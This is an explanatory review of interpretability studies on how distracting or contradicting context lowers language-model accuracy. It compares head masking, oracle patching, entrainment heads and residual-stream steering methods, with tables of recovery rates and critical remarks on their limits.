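Adding eight irrelevant paragraphs to HotpotQA questions lowered Llama's accuracy from 68% to 18%, and masking raised it back to 47%. Masking therefore recovered 29 of the 50 lost points, a recovery rate of 58%. The table shows the published average recovery rates for masking and for an "oracle" method explained below.

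| Task | Irrelevant material | Recovered by the mask | Recovered by the oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-DC (mathematics) | Extra quantities and steps | 57.3% | 96.7% |
| GSM-IC (mathematics) | One extra sentence | 58.5% | 108.8% |
| HotpotQA (multi-step questions) | Extra Wikipedia paragraphs | 48.5% | 85.5% |
| PubMedQA (medical research) | Extra abstracts | 63.3% | 99.3% |
| Average | | 56.9% | 97.6% |

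Masking the top twenty heads, including some that also help find evidence, recovered only 30.5%. This supports the decision to leave those heads alone.

The 57% average may be too high. The appendix gives 45.3% for PubMedQA instead of 63.3%, which would lower the average to about 52%. The effect also varied with the amount of added text. On HotpotQA, masking changed each model's accuracy by at most 4 points when there were four extra paragraphs, but raised it by 20 to 34 points when there were eight.

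The masked and unmasked models may also have answered different sets of questions, which would make the comparison less reliable. All the unmasked scores on HotpotQA and PubMedQA are even percentages, as they would be with 50 questions. Several masked scores are odd percentages, such as 47%, which would be impossible with that number.

It is also unclear why the mask works. On the simple facts, masking ten heads raised the logit of Llama's right answer by only 0.009 with short irrelevant texts and 0.015 with long ones, less than 1% of the drop those texts had caused. The gains on harder tasks probably don't come from reversing that drop. The added HotpotQA paragraphs contain plausible wrong answers, so the mask may help mainly by making the model less likely to repeat one.

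In a RAG system, the mask must also preserve the benefit of useful passages. When the context contained only a gold passage, masking a set of twenty intrusion heads barely reduced the probability of the right answer. When the context contained both a gold passage and irrelevant text, applying the mask to the whole context made the right answer less likely in Llama, Mistral and Qwen. Most retrieved contexts are mixed in this way, and the mask does not distinguish the useful part from the rest.

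### The broader intervention and the oracle

Kukreja and colleagues tried a much broader fix before they identified the intrusion heads. At the last token, they replaced the output of every attention head in the middle third of the layers with that head's output from a run without context. They report that this restored 41–90% of the lost logit, which is true of four models. For Qwen, the short texts had caused no loss, and the fix failed with long ones.

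The same replacement also removed 33–87% of the benefit of a gold passage. The middle heads carry information from the context whether or not it is useful, so replacing their output with that from a run without context removes the useful information too.

At each step of the answer, the oracle replaces the whole residual stream at the last token of the distracted run with the one from a run on the clean prompt, which has the question and any supporting evidence but no distractors. It does this near the end of the network, at layer 30 of 32 in Llama.

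An operator can't use this method, because it requires a clean copy of the prompt. Anyone who already knew which text was irrelevant could delete it and use the model's ordinary answer. The 97.6% is also less surprising than it sounds. By layer 30 the model has done most of the work of choosing its next token, so the oracle comes close to pasting in the answer from the clean run. It shows that the damage is present in that state, but not what caused it. (The 108.8% on GSM-IC is an average of two models, one of which scored 67% with the oracle and 64% on the clean prompt. That difference could be chance.)

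All five models in the analysis of individual heads are open-weight base models released between 2019 and 2024, with at most about 8 billion parameters. The researchers tried the oracle on models of up to 72 billion parameters, but didn't map intrusion heads in the larger ones. Later training can change which heads matter. Llama 3.1 8B and its instruction-tuned version shared only 13 of their top twenty heads. With long irrelevant texts, the ten-head mask slightly lowered the right answer's logit in the tuned version. The findings may therefore not apply to current chat models, especially those that reason before answering.

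### Copying words from the context

Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025) found in *Llama See, Llama Do* that a model becomes more likely to answer with any word that appears in its context, even a random one. They call this contextual entrainment. For example, if the word "Promotion" appears before a question about the colour of mangoes, the model becomes more likely to answer "Promotion".

The increase was often 10- to 100-fold, but usually from a very low starting point. A hundredfold rise from 0.001%, for example, reaches only 0.1%. False statements had a stronger effect than true ones, so the effect depends on the meaning of the context as well as its words.

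Context without the answer can even help. Given "In Argentina, people speak the language of", Llama 3.1 8B favoured continuations such as "love" and "football". When a sentence saying that Russian is the main language in Russia came first, it favoured "Spanish". The added sentence made clear that the prompt called for the name of a language.

Niu and colleagues then searched for the smallest set of heads they could switch off to stop the copying. For questions about capitals, the set they found had 36 of the 1,024 heads in Llama 3.1 8B. When the context mentioned another country's capital, that capital rose from about 1,757th to 38th in the model's ranking of possible next tokens. With the 36 heads off, it rose only to about 1,290th. The correct capital ranked first even with the heads on, so the copying didn't change the model's top answer.

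None of these 36 heads was among the top twenty intrusion heads that Kukreja and colleagues found in the same model. Two sets chosen at random would also have no overlap about half the time, so this doesn't show that the model uses separate heads for the two functions. Most of the intrusion heads are in the last third of the layers, and most of the copying heads are in earlier layers.

Niu and colleagues found a different set of heads for each type of fact and concluded that the sets are specific to the task. Zheng and Shi (2026), in *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions*, qualify this. They searched for the 80 heads most responsible for copying in prompts such as "The capital of Japan is Tokyo. The capital of China is", first for each of 19 types of fact and then for all types together. The set for all types shared about 33 heads with each single-type set, compared with about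 6 expected by chance.

Switching off the shared set more than reversed the harm, increasing the right answer's lead over the copied word by 1.46 times as much as the distractor had reduced it. It also preserved normal answers better than switching off the single-type sets did. A system that handles many kinds of question would therefore not need a separate set for each, though Zheng and Shi tested only short sentences with one-token answers, not retrieved documents.

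### Memory heads and context heads

Unlike an irrelevant sentence, a contradicting one offers an answer to the question. Earlier research on such conflicts looked for the components that determine whether the model gives that answer or the one it learned in training. *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models* (Yu, Merullo and Pavlick, 2023) introduced the false-capital prompts that Fouilhé and colleagues later reused, such as the one giving London as the capital of Poland. Yu and colleagues calculated how much each attention head raised the logit of "Warsaw" compared with that of "London".

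In Pythia 1.4B, one of the 384 attention heads stood out for promoting the memorised answer. When Yu and colleagues multiplied its output by −0.7, the share of answers taken from the prompt rose from 26% to 86.2%, and the share of memorised answers fell from 43% to 4%. The negative multiplier made the head suppress the memorised answer, whereas multiplying by zero would only have switched the head off.

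Increasing memorised answers was much harder, and strengthening the head raised them only to about 50%. The head also seems to specialise in geography, since the words it promotes are mostly geographical. On a broader set of facts, the same adjustment reduced both memorised and context-based answers and produced more invalid ones. So the head probably helps recall places and has no general role in whether the model answers from memory or context.

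Li, Chen and Tong (2025) found in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models* that a head's role can also depend on how the false claim is presented. They switched off heads in a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model and measured how this changed the probability of the false capital given in the context. The table shows the four heads with the largest effect when the context was one short sentence.

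| Head switched off | Short false sentence | Coherent false passage |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 8, head 0 | +18 points | +4 points |
| Layer 15, head 6 | +16 points | +8 points |
| Layer 9, head 3 | +13 points | −17 points |
| Layer 13, head 5 | +11 points | −13 points |

Two of the four heads suppressed the false answer with the short sentence but supported it with the coherent passage. Labels such as "memory head" and "context head" therefore describe what a head does with one kind of prompt and may not apply to other kinds.

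Changes to several heads can also work against each other. When Li and colleagues gave a model a coherent false passage, switching off the head that helped most raised the probability of the memorised answer from 3% to 12%. Switching off three heads raised it to 24%, but switching off ten raised it to only 14%, although switching off each of the ten alone had helped. This is probably because a change in an early layer alters what later heads receive.

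JuICE addresses this problem by running the model twice. It records the output of a few reliable attention heads in an undisturbed first run, then adds scaled copies of that output in the second. It worked better than earlier methods in most of the paper's tests, but the extra run means every answer takes more computation.

### Shifting the choice along one direction

Other researchers look for a direction in the residual stream instead of individual heads. This single combination of numbers might represent how far the model is relying on its context, whichever heads produced it. Fouilhé and colleagues converted the residual stream into logits after every layer to see where a preference between the memorised answer and the false one appears. In the model families they tested, the logits of the two answers separated clearly only in the second half of the network.

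Minder, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It*, fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to follow instructions to either ignore the context or use only the context. They found a single direction at layer 16 that encoded this choice. When a passage placed Paris in England, they could remove the instruction and make the model answer "France" or "England" by setting one value along that direction.

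The fine-tuned model gave both answers correctly for 83% of questions with this number set, compared with 95% with the written instruction. The same direction worked for 73% of questions in the ordinary instruction-tuned model, which had not been trained on the task.

In October 2026, Lou, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Which Knowledge Should LLMs Trust?*, found such a direction without fine-tuning. They compared the residual stream at the last token when the model saw only a question and when it saw the same question after a false passage:

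direction = average state without the passage − average state with the passage

new state = old state + α × direction

A positive α moves the model towards its memorised answer, and a negative α towards the passage's answer. The table shows results on questions where a false answer replaced the right one in the passage.

| Model | Memorised answers, before → after steering to memory | Passage answers, before → after steering to the passage |
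|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33.7% → 56.8% | 49.4% → 55.5% |
| Qwen3 8B | 46.5% → 54.6% | 36.7% → 56.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 32.8% → 80.9% | 52.6% → 65.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 42.2% → 59.0% | 45.8% → 60.2% |

Steering worked in both directions in all four models, but its strength varied a lot. It raised memorised answers by 48 points in Gemma and by only 8 in Qwen.

Lou and colleagues argue that the direction represents a choice between competing sources, not just general sensitivity to context. Their control only partly supports this. On one dataset, steering with the usual direction raised the share of memorised answers from 15.9% to 86.5%. Steering with a direction calculated from irrelevant passages, which don't compete with anything, raised it to 74.0%, more than four fifths of that gain. Much of the direction may therefore reflect only whether there is text before the question.

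Steering also causes errors when there is no conflict. On questions the models had answered correctly without a passage, steering towards memory lowered accuracy from 100% to between 81% and 98%, depending on the dataset. Steering towards the passage lowered it to between 86% and 92%. An operator would therefore want to use steering only when a conflict is likely.

Steering towards the passage raised Llama's score on part of RGB, a RAG benchmark, from 62% to 82%. But the passages in that part are deliberately false, and the score rewards the model for repeating them, so the change would harm a user who wants the truth. On CRAG, whose retrieved web pages are closer to ordinary use, the four models gained only 1.1 to 2.5 points.

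Steering can make a model rely more on its memory or on a passage, but an operator must still decide which one to trust. Steering also requires access to the model's internal state, so people who use a closed model through a company's API can't use it.
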